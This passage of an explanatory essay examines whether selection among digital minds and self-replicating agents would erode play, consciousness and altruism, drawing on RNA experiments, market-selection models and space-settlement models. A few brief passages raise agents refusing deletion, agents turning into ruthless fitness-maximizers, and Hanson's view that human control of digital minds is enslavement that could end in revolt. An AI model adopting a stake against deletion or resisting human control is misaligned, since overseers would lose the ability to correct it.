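Kaj Sotala (2012) is more pessimistic. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, he argues that human nature has lasted because our environment, bodies and minds constrain us. People think for themselves partly because machines can't do it for them, and they remain separate individuals partly because they can't merge their brains. Once technology removes these constraints, the traits that depended on them become a burden, as eyes do for fish in a dark cave. He illustrates this with an experiment from the laboratory of Sol Spiegelman, whose RNA work also provided Lewontin's examples of selection without life.

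### Spiegelman's experiment

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, began with the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. This RNA normally carries instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. The experimenters put it in a test tube with raw materials and the finished enzyme, so it no longer needed those instructions. It only had to keep whatever the enzyme needed to recognise and copy it.

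After 20 minutes the experimenters moved a small sample into a fresh tube, and they repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. They gradually cut the time between transfers to five minutes, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first.

The tubes stopped producing infectious RNA after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their length and were multiplying 15 times as fast. Their shorter length made them multiply about six times as fast. The rest of the increase came from the enzyme building RNA 2.6 times as fast, which the experimenters attributed partly to a better fit between the enzyme and the molecules.

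Sotala gives a larger loss of 95%, from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations, but the 1967 paper doesn't support these figures. A transfer is also not the same as a generation, because the RNA had to multiply about twelvefold between transfers just to maintain its numbers.

The experiment shows that replicators can quickly lose abilities their environment no longer requires, even ones that were once essential. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to minds. Every extra base slows the copying of an RNA molecule, but an upload that remembers how to dance uses only a little storage for that memory unless it dances. The RNA also had only one task, while digital workers would need to keep many more abilities because they would have to satisfy customers and learn new tasks to pay for their hardware.

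It also matters that the enzyme was supplied from outside. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes RNA that encoded its own copying enzyme and diversified into several coexisting lineages, some hosts and some parasites. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes simulated replicators among which short parasites appeared almost immediately. The other replicators became shorter too, but then evolved a way to slow replication down, which reduced the difference in speed. Replicators that depend on one another therefore don't necessarily become as simple as possible, though they could become more complex without gaining anything that people value.

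### McCluskey's reply

McCluskey responded to Bostrom and Alexander in a 2017 post on Bayesian Investor. He considers what would happen if something people fear losing, such as consciousness or fun, disappeared all at once or in millions of small steps.

If X disappears in one step and nobody can observe it, we will never know whether we have lost it. McCluskey also suspects that many people care about X only in the abstract, like people who worry that cameras steal souls until they find a use for a camera. He takes this inconsistency as evidence that X isn't very important to them. That inference seems hasty, because people often neglect their health when they are busy and still have good reason to value it. McCluskey is more concerned about something like happiness, which is real but hard to measure. Farming or the industrial revolution may have lowered it more or less permanently, and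 preventing that would have required unusual global coordination.

McCluskey worries more about gradual loss. Anyone might find it attractive to give up a millionth of the features they care about in return for twice as much of all the others, but after a million such trades nothing would be left. He thinks this is what Bostrom's outsourcers would do, and he expects incentives to push in a bad direction. He is slightly reassured that selfish agents would have little reason to accept the last step, because it would be a single identifiable loss, but by then there might be very little left to save.

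He sees no large problem with workers who lack X as long as their owners keep full control of them. The danger is that they might settle distant galaxies and keep everyone else out after their owners had died or lost control.

He thinks the urgency depends on how much efficiency an agent gains by losing X. If uploading itself destroyed X, uploads would multiply so much faster than humans that people would have to act before uploads made up 1% of the population. Edits to existing ems would probably bring smaller gains and leave more time to respond. The replicator equation supports this reasoning. A variant takes about 460 generations to grow from 1% to half of the population if its selective advantage, s, is 0.01, but fewer than five if s is 1.

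Constant work troubles McCluskey less, because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy it without losing much of what he values. The work might also end once agents had turned all the nearby matter into the best possible computers and sent out probes to settle the rest of the universe. They would then have no reason to keep working and could use those computers for fun. He thinks this could fail mainly if agents had to keep defending themselves against hostile neighbours, or if the tiny amount of storage taken up by the instructions for valuing fun became a significant disadvantage over many rounds of reproduction.

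### Whether the workers would be happy

Even if minds that enjoy work are possible, owners may not choose them. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), considers an economy in which investors can adjust an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. They would select whichever mood produced the most work.

That mood might be joyful eagerness, in which case the workers' lives could be wonderful, or it might be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom says we don't know which. Surveys find that people today are fairly happy on average, at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he considers it risky to extrapolate from this to uploads. Even if our level of happiness was adaptive for hunter-gatherers, it might not be for modified uploads in virtual reality.

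Human cheerfulness may have evolved as a signal of good health and good standing with others. If so, he suggests, its future might depend on whether it kept that function. It might soon lose that function among uploads, because anyone who can set their mood at will can fake cheerfulness with almost no effort.

Even if the workers were happy, people would disagree about whether this was enough. Hanson notes that many of the people we most admire are workaholics, and he can't accept that similarly work-focused ems would have no value. Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world whose inhabitants love working 18 hours a day, but he adds that *Brave New World* also offers full employment and plenty of food. McCluskey's contented workers would remove most of the objection to the all-work scenario if only felt satisfaction matters, but if friendship and art matter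 for their own sake, a world without them would still lack much of value.

### How the answer on consciousness depends on the theory

We can observe whether an agent plays or has friends, but we need a theory of consciousness to judge whether an efficient agent would be conscious.

Functionalists hold that a system is conscious if it processes information in the right way, whatever it is made of. Bostrom similarly assumes that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. If functionalists are right, an accurate upload would be conscious, and selection would preserve its consciousness as long as efficient work required the right kind of processing.

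Functionalists disagree about which kind of functional organization makes a system conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when its contents are available to many mental processes at once. Sharing information widely seems useful for planning and dealing with surprises, so on this theory many capable agents might be conscious. Even a set of rented modules might be conscious if they shared their results in the right way. But if consciousness needs a more specifically human arrangement, such as feelings that depend on regulating a body, then efficient designs could easily lack it. Bostrom thinks competition could easily make machine intelligence less and less like a brain, either because engineers build new systems from scratch or because uploads keep modifying themselves. He adds that pleasure and pain might disappear too, if a more advanced agent were better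 motivated by an explicit representation of its goals.

Some philosophers think that consciousness requires a living brain. On their view, no upload is ever conscious, so competition among uploads can't be what eliminates consciousness. Consciousness would be lost at the scan, and the loss would spread as uploads displaced biological people. Caplan, who doubts that uploads would be conscious, complains in his Econlib review that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind".

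Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system. Two computers could therefore run the same program and produce the same work while differing in how conscious they were. Buyers who cared only about price and output would choose the cheaper machine, so the survival of the more conscious one would depend on the cost of its hardware.

Finally, consciousness may be a by-product of certain processes, with no effects of its own. Selection would then preserve it only as long as those processes remained the cheapest way to do the work. If engineers found a cheaper way that didn't produce consciousness, selection would favor it, because customers would get the same work at a lower price.

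## Saving, patience and values that can wait

An agent that values play can postpone it. It could work for a thousand years, invest everything it earned and enjoy itself afterwards. Fitness here means the rate at which an owner's resources grow, so competition that ruins agents who spend on pleasure as they go might leave such an agent unharmed.

### Wealth instead of copies

The number of running copies is a poor guide to a lineage's prospects. A thousand copies on rented computers disappear if they can't pay the rent, whereas a single agent that owns that many computers can fill them with copies whenever it likes. The number of copies matters more if somebody hands out resources per head. Bostrom points out that a welfare programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt if uploads could reproduce without limit.

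Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 3% a year. One spends 1% of her wealth each year on music and games, and the other reinvests all of his. Her wealth grows at 2% a year and his at 3%, compounded continuously, so after 1,000 years she has about 1/22,000 as much as he does.

A third owner loves music as much as the first but invests everything for 1,000 years. Her wealth grows as fast as the second owner's during that time, because they do the same thing. When she starts to spend, she has about 44,000 times as much as the first owner spent on music over the millennium. Finite resources would end 3% growth long before then, but she would still have kept her share of the resources.

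### Patience and accuracy in markets

Economists have studied this kind of competition to find out whether markets eventually put wealth in the hands of well-informed traders. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, modelled traders who decide how much to consume and which assets to hold. Markets are complete, meaning that for every possible event, traders can buy an asset that pays out only if that event happens. The traders differ in the probabilities they assign to events and in their discount factor, β, which is the weight they give to consumption in the next period relative to this one.

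Each trader has a survival index:

ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of an event, q is the trader's estimate of it, and the sum runs over all possible events. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct, and positive otherwise. If a trader's index is lower than another trader's, the first trader's consumption tends to zero.

Suppose two traders have correct beliefs and discount factors (β) of 0.98 and 0.96. With logarithmic utility, each consumes a fraction 1 − β of wealth per period, so the patient trader consumes 2% and the other 4%. They invest the rest in the same way. The ratio of the patient trader's wealth to the other's therefore grows by a factor of 0.98/0.96, or about 1.021, each period and doubles about every 34 periods. The difference between their survival indexes, 0.0206, is the selection coefficient.

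Mistaken beliefs can cancel the advantage of patience. Suppose the traders can bet on a fair coin, and the patient one thinks it lands heads 65% of the time. She puts 65% of her investment on heads and 35% on tails, while the other trader divides his equally. After one head and one tail, her bets have multiplied her wealth relative to his by 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. This loss more than offsets what she gains by saving, and her relative wealth halves about every 26 periods. If she believed the chance of heads was 60%, her patience would just outweigh her error and she would very slowly take over. Market odds would then imply a chance of heads of about 60%, because she would own nearly everything.

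The survival index doesn't depend on what the traders want to consume. If one spends her money on poetry and another spends his on monuments to himself, neither has an advantage as long as they are equally patient and equally well informed. Their attitudes to risk don't affect the index either, provided that each extra unit of consumption is worth less to them than the last and that a trader with almost nothing places a very high value on a small increase.

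Attitudes to risk affected survival in Blume and Easley's earlier model (1992), in which traders had fixed saving rates. *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* summarizes the result: the best rule for survival was to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, a generalization of the Kelly rule, and a better-informed trader who followed another rule could vanish. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that risk attitudes can also matter when traders choose how much to save. If groups contain traders with differing beliefs, a more risk-averse group saves less in total and vanishes, other things being equal.

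### When markets are incomplete

The usual result is that markets select for correct beliefs among equally patient traders, but Blume and Easley (2010) note in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* that this can fail when markets are incomplete. A false belief might then make its holder richer. Imagine an upload that wrongly expects a shortage of computers and therefore consumes 2% of its wealth a year, while a better-informed upload consumes 4%. In a complete market, the better-informed upload could profit by selling the other insurance against the shortage. If nobody sells such insurance, the mistaken upload saves more, and its wealth relative to the better-informed upload's doubles about every 34 years.

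Markets for digital agents may well be incomplete. An upload might find no one willing to insure it against a change in the law or the theft of its only backup. Some restrictions on trading could help agents with poor judgement by limiting how much they can lose in bets. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank complete markets against markets with borrowing limits or transaction costs when traders hold different beliefs.

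The conclusion that less patient traders end up with nothing may also fail if total resources grow too quickly. In the example with discount factors of 0.98 and 0.96, the impatient trader's share tends to zero whatever the growth rate. But if the economy grew at 5% per period, his consumption would eventually grow at almost 3%, so he would be outcompeted only in the second of Bostrom's two senses.

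Norman, another economist, points out that the standard results also take the path of the economy as given. A lineage that owned most of the world's computers could change that path, for instance by deciding which technologies to develop.

### Expanding first and paying later

In 2012 Shulman imagined two civilizations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the first would be almost exactly as competitive, because it could also expand at nearly full speed and wait to create those lives until it had reached the most distant galaxies within its range.

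A self-replicating probe that expands first and acts on its values later would only have to carry extra instructions for what to do in the end. Any such probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge. Shulman suggested that the instructions might add a billionth to this data and, since most of a probe's mass isn't data storage, slow it by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind a probe without them. Random events such as meteorite impacts would matter much more. Error-correcting codes could protect the instructions during the journey.

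The loss from slower growth compounds, unlike the delay from slower travel. If caring about happiness slowed an owner's growth by one millionth a year in an economy where resources kept changing hands, her share would fall from a half to 1% in about 4.6 million years. Crossing 10 billion light-years takes far longer. Shulman's argument is therefore stronger for a race that ends than for a market that continues indefinitely.

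Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, applied similar reasoning to values in general. Suppose one person wants a universe full of happy people, and a rival wants a universe full of his own copies. If he starts expanding, she will acquire resources too, or join with others to stop him, before she turns to making people happy. If both plan well, selection doesn't favour his values over hers, but Christiano expects it to favour patience, because people who care about the distant future will invest in influencing it.

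He explains why this hasn't happened in biology. Animals have drives that usually lead to offspring, but they don't work backwards from a goal centuries away. Humans also can't reliably pass on their values, because their children are such inexact copies of them. Organizations have the same difficulty, since a foundation can expand only by hiring people, whose values gradually pull it back towards those of the labour pool. Someone who could directly choose her successors' values would not have this problem.

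Christiano concluded from this that the future would probably be more altruistic than the present. He expects preferences about one's own near future to lose influence, and he thinks people's wishes for the distant future resemble their stated moral views. But patience doesn't guarantee altruism. An upload with backups could care about its own comfort a million years from now, and a tyrant could want his monuments to last forever.

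Christiano also thinks that altruists would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. On that view, a small share can still produce a lot of value, though 1/22,000 is far less than 1%. *Should we expect the future to be good* breaks his argument into three premises and a conclusion, but holds that too many unknown factors will shape the future for anyone to assign a precise probability to its being good.

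### Wanting descendants directly

Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, expects selection to change ultimate goals as well as behaviour. Bostrom thought a direct desire for offspring could evolve if technology and society stopped changing. Hanson expects this desire to evolve even in varied and changing environments, where it would guide action better than the present human mess of habits and desires. He predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants.

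He applies this to artificial descendants as well as biological ones. He thinks rules about reproduction wouldn't prevent it, because selection would then favour those who gained influence over whoever made the rules. He allows that in some environments maximizing reproduction might also achieve other values, but he thinks such environments could be hard to maintain. The only alternative he sees is for a strong civilization-wide government to stop evolution or nearly stop it. He doesn't think this is worth doing, because a civilization that stopped changing might slowly rot.

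For a long time, an agent with the values Hanson predicts would behave much like one of Christiano's patient altruists. Both would earn, save and make copies of themselves. Selection acts on what agents do, so it could favour Hanson's agent only if the altruist planned less well or stopped expanding sooner.

Hanson's argument about better guidance is convincing for creatures with a jumble of drives, as the effect of contraception on human family size shows. It is weaker for an altruistic agent that understands why it needs resources, because such an agent can adopt the rule "expand now" as easily as one that wants descendants for their own sake. The two differ more clearly once the altruist decides it is time to spend its resources.

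### Waiting too long

The music lover who waited 1,000 years might find reasons to keep waiting. At a 3% return, waiting another year always buys 3% more music. Even if she values next year's music at only 98% of this year's, waiting looks slightly better, because 1.03 × 0.98 is about 1.009. If she cares only about the total, she will keep waiting until growth falls below about 2% a year, which will eventually happen because resources are finite.

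She also needs a time when she can spend without losing what she already has. If rivals can keep taking computers from anyone who grows more slowly, she will begin to lose her share as soon as she starts to play. In Shulman's scenario, that danger passes once every reachable star system has an owner, because nobody then gains by burning resources to travel faster. Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep a large share but noted that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

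Theft makes waiting riskier. If a saver has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, she has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of still owning anything after 1,000 years. Her expected wealth still grows as long as her return exceeds the risk, but nearly all of it comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. Keeping the wealth in many places would help against burglars, but not against a conqueror who took everything at once. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that settlers would be safe from conquest because they could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss.

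### Values that cannot wait

An agent can postpone play, art and leisure if it will still want them later. A lineage might also be able to postpone consciousness, if it could store the design of a conscious mind and run it after the competition ends. But an agent can't postpone honesty, because one that deceives its customers for a thousand years and then stops has still been dishonest. It also can't postpone refusing to accept deletion, because it may be deleted before then.

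The same problem arises for anyone who wants to avoid causing suffering during the expansion. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes how an advanced AI might use subroutines so similar to the pain programs in human brains that we would consider them to suffer. It might use them widely if profit and power took precedence over pity. The essay estimates a chance of about 70% that space colonization by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduces, not counting happiness.

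Suppose that avoiding such subroutines slows a lineage's growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year. After 1,000 years the lineage has about 37% of the wealth of an equally patient rival that uses them, and after 10,000 years it has about 1/22,000. The lineage cannot avoid this loss by using the subroutines now and acting on its values later, because the suffering would already have happened.

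Shulman thought a fast expansion would involve fairly little suffering compared with what settlers could do afterwards, since probes would consist mainly of fuel, propulsion and shielding and have little room for computation. This argument is less reassuring for a long period of economic growth on Earth, where much of the capital would be computers running minds. Settlers might also try to compensate for the suffering by creating a great many happy lives later. That would satisfy someone who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, but not someone who thinks it wrong to make one mind suffer for the benefit of others.

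### A race that never ends

A frontier that keeps moving is the hardest case for patient agents. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. It assumes that technology is fixed, that settlers' values vary or can change, and that colonies are free to act on those values. In the model, no one can enforce property rights in an unsettled oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. It also assumes that the expansion has gone on long enough for selection to determine behaviour at the frontier.

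If R is the amount a colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed and A is the number that must set out for one to survive the journey, the number of surviving seeds per colony is

G = R/(C × A)

If a colony can make 1,000 seeds and one in ten survives, then G, the average number of seeds that survive to found a colony, is 100. Some such colonies could give up part of this surplus to launch sooner or build faster seeds, and their descendants would pull ahead. This continues until no surplus is left. At a stable leading edge, G equals one, so on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found a colony.

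A colony that withheld 1% of its launch resources to support happy lives would have an average of 0.99 successors instead of one. After 1,000 generations at the same speed, its expected number of descendants at the leading edge would be about 1/23,000 of what it would otherwise have been.

Hanson's settlers are patient about investments whose returns keep up with the wave of settlement. Once the wave has reached a steady pattern, they don't discount those returns at all, but they do discount returns that fall behind it. If settlers who drop back keep these preferences, they hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes most of the easy kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

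However, Hanson also lets settlers adapt their behaviour to their position in space and time. A lineage could therefore race as hard as any other while at the frontier, and instruct any colony that fell too far behind to start creating happy lives. Selection at the frontier could not act against this instruction, because the lineage would behave just like its rivals there. The instruction would put the lineage at a disadvantage only if colonies in the rear could still help their relatives at the front, for example by sending them useful information.

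Slower settlers might also use what the first wave left behind. Hanson suggests that collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile for the first wave, but patient settlers could wait that long. If they left from the same place and travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would have reached about half its volume at any given time. He calls these slower waves perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis.

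Sandberg doubts that fast settlement would waste much. Hanson's seeds make short journeys over many generations, which gives selection plenty of time to act. The probes Sandberg considers travel directly to distant galaxies, so they need few generations. Dust and radiation also limit the probes' speed, and burning more fuel gains nothing once everyone has reached that limit. He calculates that the mass of one solar system, converted perfectly into energy and probes, could send over 500 billion tonnes of probes to each of 10¹⁵ stars in a supercluster at about 96% of the speed of light.

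In his model, saving can even help a group win the race. One group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years if it left directly, but it can arrive in 214 by gathering resources from nearby stars first. It loses if it spends more than 40 years gathering them.

Settlers would also eventually run out of new territory. The universe is expanding so fast that, by Sandberg's estimate, they could never reach anything beyond about 16 billion light-years. Patient agents could stop racing once there was nothing left to claim, if their values survived until then.

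Sandberg still sees two cases in which large-scale waste would be rational. Settlers might launch huge numbers of probes because few would survive a dangerous route, or because they had reached the speed limit and each extra probe gave them another chance of arriving first. He adds that using resources too early could reduce their eventual value by a factor of 10³⁰. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that settlers' behaviour would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg warns that they would have to agree on ground rules before they were too far apart to enforce them.

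## Copying fidelity, drift and self-redesign

An agent that postpones play for a thousand years will still want to play at the end only if its values survive all the copying, learning and upgrading in between. Before the discussion of Harris's model, fitness means the rate at which a type makes copies.

### Error correction

Copying a digital mind exactly is comparatively easy. Suppose an operator stores three copies of a mind, and each bit in each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping each year. Once a year the operator compares the copies and resets each bit to the majority value. A bit then goes wrong only if it flips in at least two copies in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. With 21 copies, it would have to flip in at least 11. Even for a mind of a trillion bits, the chance of any uncorrected error in a billion years would then be about one in three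 million.

Calculations like this support the claim that a digital civilization could preserve its values for millions or even billions of years, but they assume that errors occur independently in each copy. A fault in the program that compares the copies, or an intruder with access to all of them, could corrupt all 21 at once.

Another precaution Bostrom describes for self-replicating machines is to encrypt their control systems. Almost any random change would then destroy the machine instead of producing a working variant.

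Deciding what the operator should store is harder. If an agent keeps its goals in a separate file, it can learn and improve the rest of itself while the file stays the same. Nobody knows of such a file in the human brain. An upload's kindness may depend on the same connections as its memories and habits, in which case ordinary learning could change it.

Another option is to store a whole mind. When a difficult choice came up, officials could start a fresh copy from the saved state and ask for its opinion. The saved state would never drift, but the copy would know nothing that had happened since the scan. A copy of a mind saved in 2100 would need a long briefing before it could judge a dispute in 3100. Whoever wrote the briefing could influence the answer, and the copy's values might change as it learned about the new world.

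### New variants from learning and upgrades

Bostrom agrees that advanced agents could make copying errors negligible, but he doubts that they could stop new variants from appearing. Uploads that exchange mental modules could end up with combinations that behave unexpectedly. Upgrading one ability might have unforeseen effects on the rest of the mind. An agent could also become a ruthless fitness-maximizer, either by developing in a way that showed no sign when it was created or by picking up the idea from others.

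A society might be able to prevent all this only by banning experiments, enhancement and social change. Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself. The ban also would not deal with founders who already wanted to maximize their fitness, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

He therefore gives prevention a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values. Such laws could delay the arrival of hostile variants. Suppose that in a population of a million agents, one copy in a million becomes a variant with a 1% advantage. One variant would appear per generation, with about a 1% chance of not dying out by chance early on, so the first to establish itself would arrive after about 100 generations on average, or about two years at a week per generation. If precautions made these variants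 a hundred times rarer, the average wait would be about 190 years. Once established, a variant would still spread as fast as it would have without the precautions.

Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" for agents who want to change themselves without losing their values. Before an upgrade, an agent gives someone it trusts the power to reverse the change. An upload could appoint a copy of itself, which would undo the upgrade within a set period if it judged the change was for the worse.

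Having an earlier copy review each upgrade should work best against sudden changes, because small losses can accumulate. If each overseer is a copy made just before the latest upgrade, and accepts any result that keeps 99% of what it values, a hundred upgrades could leave only about 37% of the original values. Keeping the first copy as the permanent overseer would avoid this, but it might not understand later upgrades. A lineage that spends one day in a hundred on review will also multiply about 1% more slowly than one that skips it, unless the review catches harmful mistakes.

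Bostrom adds that if eudaemonic agents sometimes turn into other types, or have offspring of other types, at least as many agents must change in the opposite direction. The rate required of the other agents can be high when the eudaemonic type is common. If it makes up 90% of the population and 1% of its members change type each generation, 9% of the other agents would have to become eudaemonic to keep the shares constant. If the others also multiplied 1% faster, the figure would be almost 10%.

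### Cultural drift

Values can also change across a whole society. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers norms and marks of status. People find these hard to vary on their own because they share them with their associates, whereas a firm can try a new tool while its neighbours keep the old one. Hanson argues that such norms improve mainly through selection among cultures.

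He believes that this process has weakened. Compared with a few centuries ago, norms change faster within cultures, fewer cultures fail, and those that remain are less varied. He calls it plausible, though not obvious, that norms are now drifting away from what helps a culture survive. His main example is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually stop innovation. Before that happens, he expects about as much further progress as earlier rates would have produced in a bit more than half a century.

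Digital minds modeled on humans would get many of their values from their culture, so they might have the same problem. Hanson expects everything to change faster among them, with an economy that might double every few months, so he measures selection and drift relative to the overall pace of change. By that measure, he sees no reason for their norms to drift at a very different rate from ours. But he expects selection to be much stronger, because unrestricted copying would push wages down to subsistence and expose cultures to poverty, disease and war again. A commenter asked whether a virtual world couldn't easily prevent these, especially disease.

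Hanson is less sure whether digital minds would have varied cultures. Cheaper travel and communication would push them towards a single world culture, but groups might handle the transition from biological to digital life differently and so create new cultures. Human control adds to the uncertainty, because digital minds that humans effectively enslaved might be unable to form cultures with norms of their own. In that case, drift would continue for everyone until the digital minds revolted. Hanson considers this a neglected downside of AI safety efforts. He would let digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have done without them, even if the changes came sooner.

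The post is informed speculation and does not measure drift in any culture. Its remedy, stronger selection among cultures, could also remove traits that people value, because it favours norms that help a culture grow or survive. For example, it might reverse a drift towards long holidays and small families, even if people valued both.

### Traits that keep reappearing

In the earlier Price equation example, play survived at a low share because some non-players' copies took it up again. Adding such newcomers to the replicator equation shows where the share settles. Let x be the share of agents that play, s the reduction in growth rate caused by play, and v the rate at which non-players' lineages take up play again. Selection removes players at the rate s x(1 − x), and new players appear at the rate v(1 − x), so

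dx/dt = (1 − x)(v − s x)

The share of players, x, stops changing when x = v/s, where v is the fraction of non-players who take up play each generation and s is the amount by which play reduces growth per generation. Biologists call this mutation–selection balance, and usually apply the term to harmful mutations that selection keeps removing. If play reduces growth by 0.01 and one non-player in 10,000 takes it up each generation, players make up 1% of the population. If v is at least as large as s, the share of players rises to 100% despite the disadvantage.

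At the 1% balance, the trait lasts much longer than any particular group of players because new players keep replacing the old ones. The descendants of today's players lose about 1% of their share each generation, so a newly playful family lasts about 100 generations on average. This might satisfy someone who wants the world always to contain some play, but not members of a playful lineage who hope their line will survive.

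Players grow more slowly by s and make up v/s of the population, so they lower its average growth rate by s × v/s = v, regardless of s. If play slowed players' growth ten times as much, players would be ten times as rare, and the average growth rate would be the same. A society that wanted to keep recreating play at a low rate would therefore lose little growth, however inefficient play was.

Random errors may switch off a complex trait, but they are very unlikely to rebuild friendship or a sense of humour in a mind that has lost them. Exact copying and error correction would prevent even those rare cases. Among uploads, v would depend on other sources of new players, such as learning from old books, borrowing modules from playful minds or restoring old scans. An archive that revived one playful upload for every 10,000 other agents in each generation would give roughly the v in the example.

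### Survival of the flattest

In 1966, the geneticists Kimura and Maruyama showed that mutation reduces a population's average fitness to e^(−μ) times that of its fastest type, where μ is the mutation rate. As in the example of play, the reduction doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is. Population geneticists treated this as a complete solution for more than 30 years, but it holds only if the fastest type has no neutral mutations, meaning mutations that leave its fitness unchanged (Wilke and Adami, 2003, *Evolution of mutational robustness*). When some mutations are neutral, types can differ in how well they tolerate mutation, and selection can favour tolerance over speed.

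The reason is that a strain grows at the rate

σQ

where σ is how fast its members copy themselves and Q is the fraction of their offspring that still work. Suppose half of all offspring carry a mutation. In strain A, one mutation in ten is harmless and the rest are fatal, so 55% of its offspring survive. In strain B, one in five is harmless and 60% survive. B therefore grows about 9% faster if both copy at the same speed. If every offspring carried a mutation, 10% of A's and 20% of B's would survive, and B would grow twice as fast.

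If strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as strain B, A wins when mutations are rare, but B wins once more than about 91% of offspring carry a mutation. The slower strain can win because many more of its mutated offspring can reproduce.

Biologists picture this as a landscape in which height represents fitness and nearby points represent similar designs. A fast but fragile type sits on a tall, narrow peak, while a slower but more tolerant type sits on a low, broad one. When mutations are frequent, most descendants of the fast type fall off its peak, while the slower type's descendants stay near the top of theirs. The slower type can therefore outcompete the fast one, an effect known as "survival of the flattest".

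Harris gives a formula for a peak shaped like a bell curve in d dimensions. If f is its height and ν is the variance of mutations divided by the square of the peak's width, the population grows by a factor of

λ = f × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

per generation. In two dimensions, a peak of height 1.5 with ν = 1 gives a growth factor of 0.57, while a broader peak of height 1 with ν = 0.1 gives 0.73, so the lower peak wins. If the variance of mutations were a hundred times smaller, the factors would be 1.36 and 0.97, and the higher peak would win.

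In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) tested the idea on small programs that copied themselves with errors and competed for limited resources. From each of 40 ancestors, they started two populations in identical environments, one with four times the mutation rate of the other, and let them evolve for 1,000 generations.

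In 12 of the 40 pairs, the strain from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its partner without mutations. In two of these pairs, it was more than ten times as fast. The experimenters then had the strains in each of the 12 pairs compete directly at various mutation rates. The faster strain won every contest at low rates, but in every pair the slower strain won once the rate was high enough, which in one pair was about 1.25 mutations per copy. In a Caltech news release, Wilke described the result as a trade between replication speed and robustness.

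Such a slow but robust strain can also invade from a single copy. According to Wilke and Adami, that copy has a chance of taking over if the strain it founds would outgrow the incumbents, even though the founder copies itself more slowly than they do. They also report that the organisms became robust by adding redundancy and giving up highly optimized functions, not by lengthening their genomes, though researchers didn't understand the details well.

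The evidence from living things was weaker at the time. Wilke and Adami found no clear case of a robust virus strain beating a faster one. In one much-cited experiment, a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus took over when it started at about a tenth of the population but not at a thousandth. Bad luck or frequency dependence could have explained this equally well. Harris says that later virus experiments, published in 2007, confirmed the prediction.

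For exact copies of uploads, the mutation rate is close to zero and the faster type should win. Robustness matters more when agents often alter themselves, because a slower design could win if its altered successors usually worked. Some spare capacity in a mind might therefore survive competition. Spare capacity isn't valuable in itself, however, and play or friendship would benefit only if they helped altered successors keep working. Unlike the organisms in the experiment, designers can also test changes and discard the failures before running many copies, which would reduce the disadvantage of fragile designs.

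### Agents that design their successors

Harris considers random mutation a poor model for agents that redesign themselves, because their lineages could change drastically in one generation and never return to an earlier design. These lineages would have many designs to move to. The number of programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of those programs would crash or do nothing useful.

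He therefore models evolution on an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a fixed probability. Humans do not control these probabilities in the model, because a program does whatever its code makes it do. But they control fitness, which from here on means the computing resources they give to a program's descendants. They might set a program's fitness based on its performance at assigned tasks, or on their own judgement after talking to it and testing its successors.

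A program's immediate fitness can be a poor guide to the success of its lineage. Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of a program and let Z(n) be the total size of its lineage after n generations. The lineage exponent is

g = lim Z(n)^(1/n) as n → ∞

A lineage's exponent is the long-run geometric mean of its average fitness. For example, a program with a fitness of 1 might design successors that all have a fitness of 3, while a rival and all its successors have a fitness of 2. After one generation, the rival's lineage is twice as large. After three generations, the first lineage is ahead by 9 to 8, and its lead keeps growing because its exponent is 3 and the rival's is 2.

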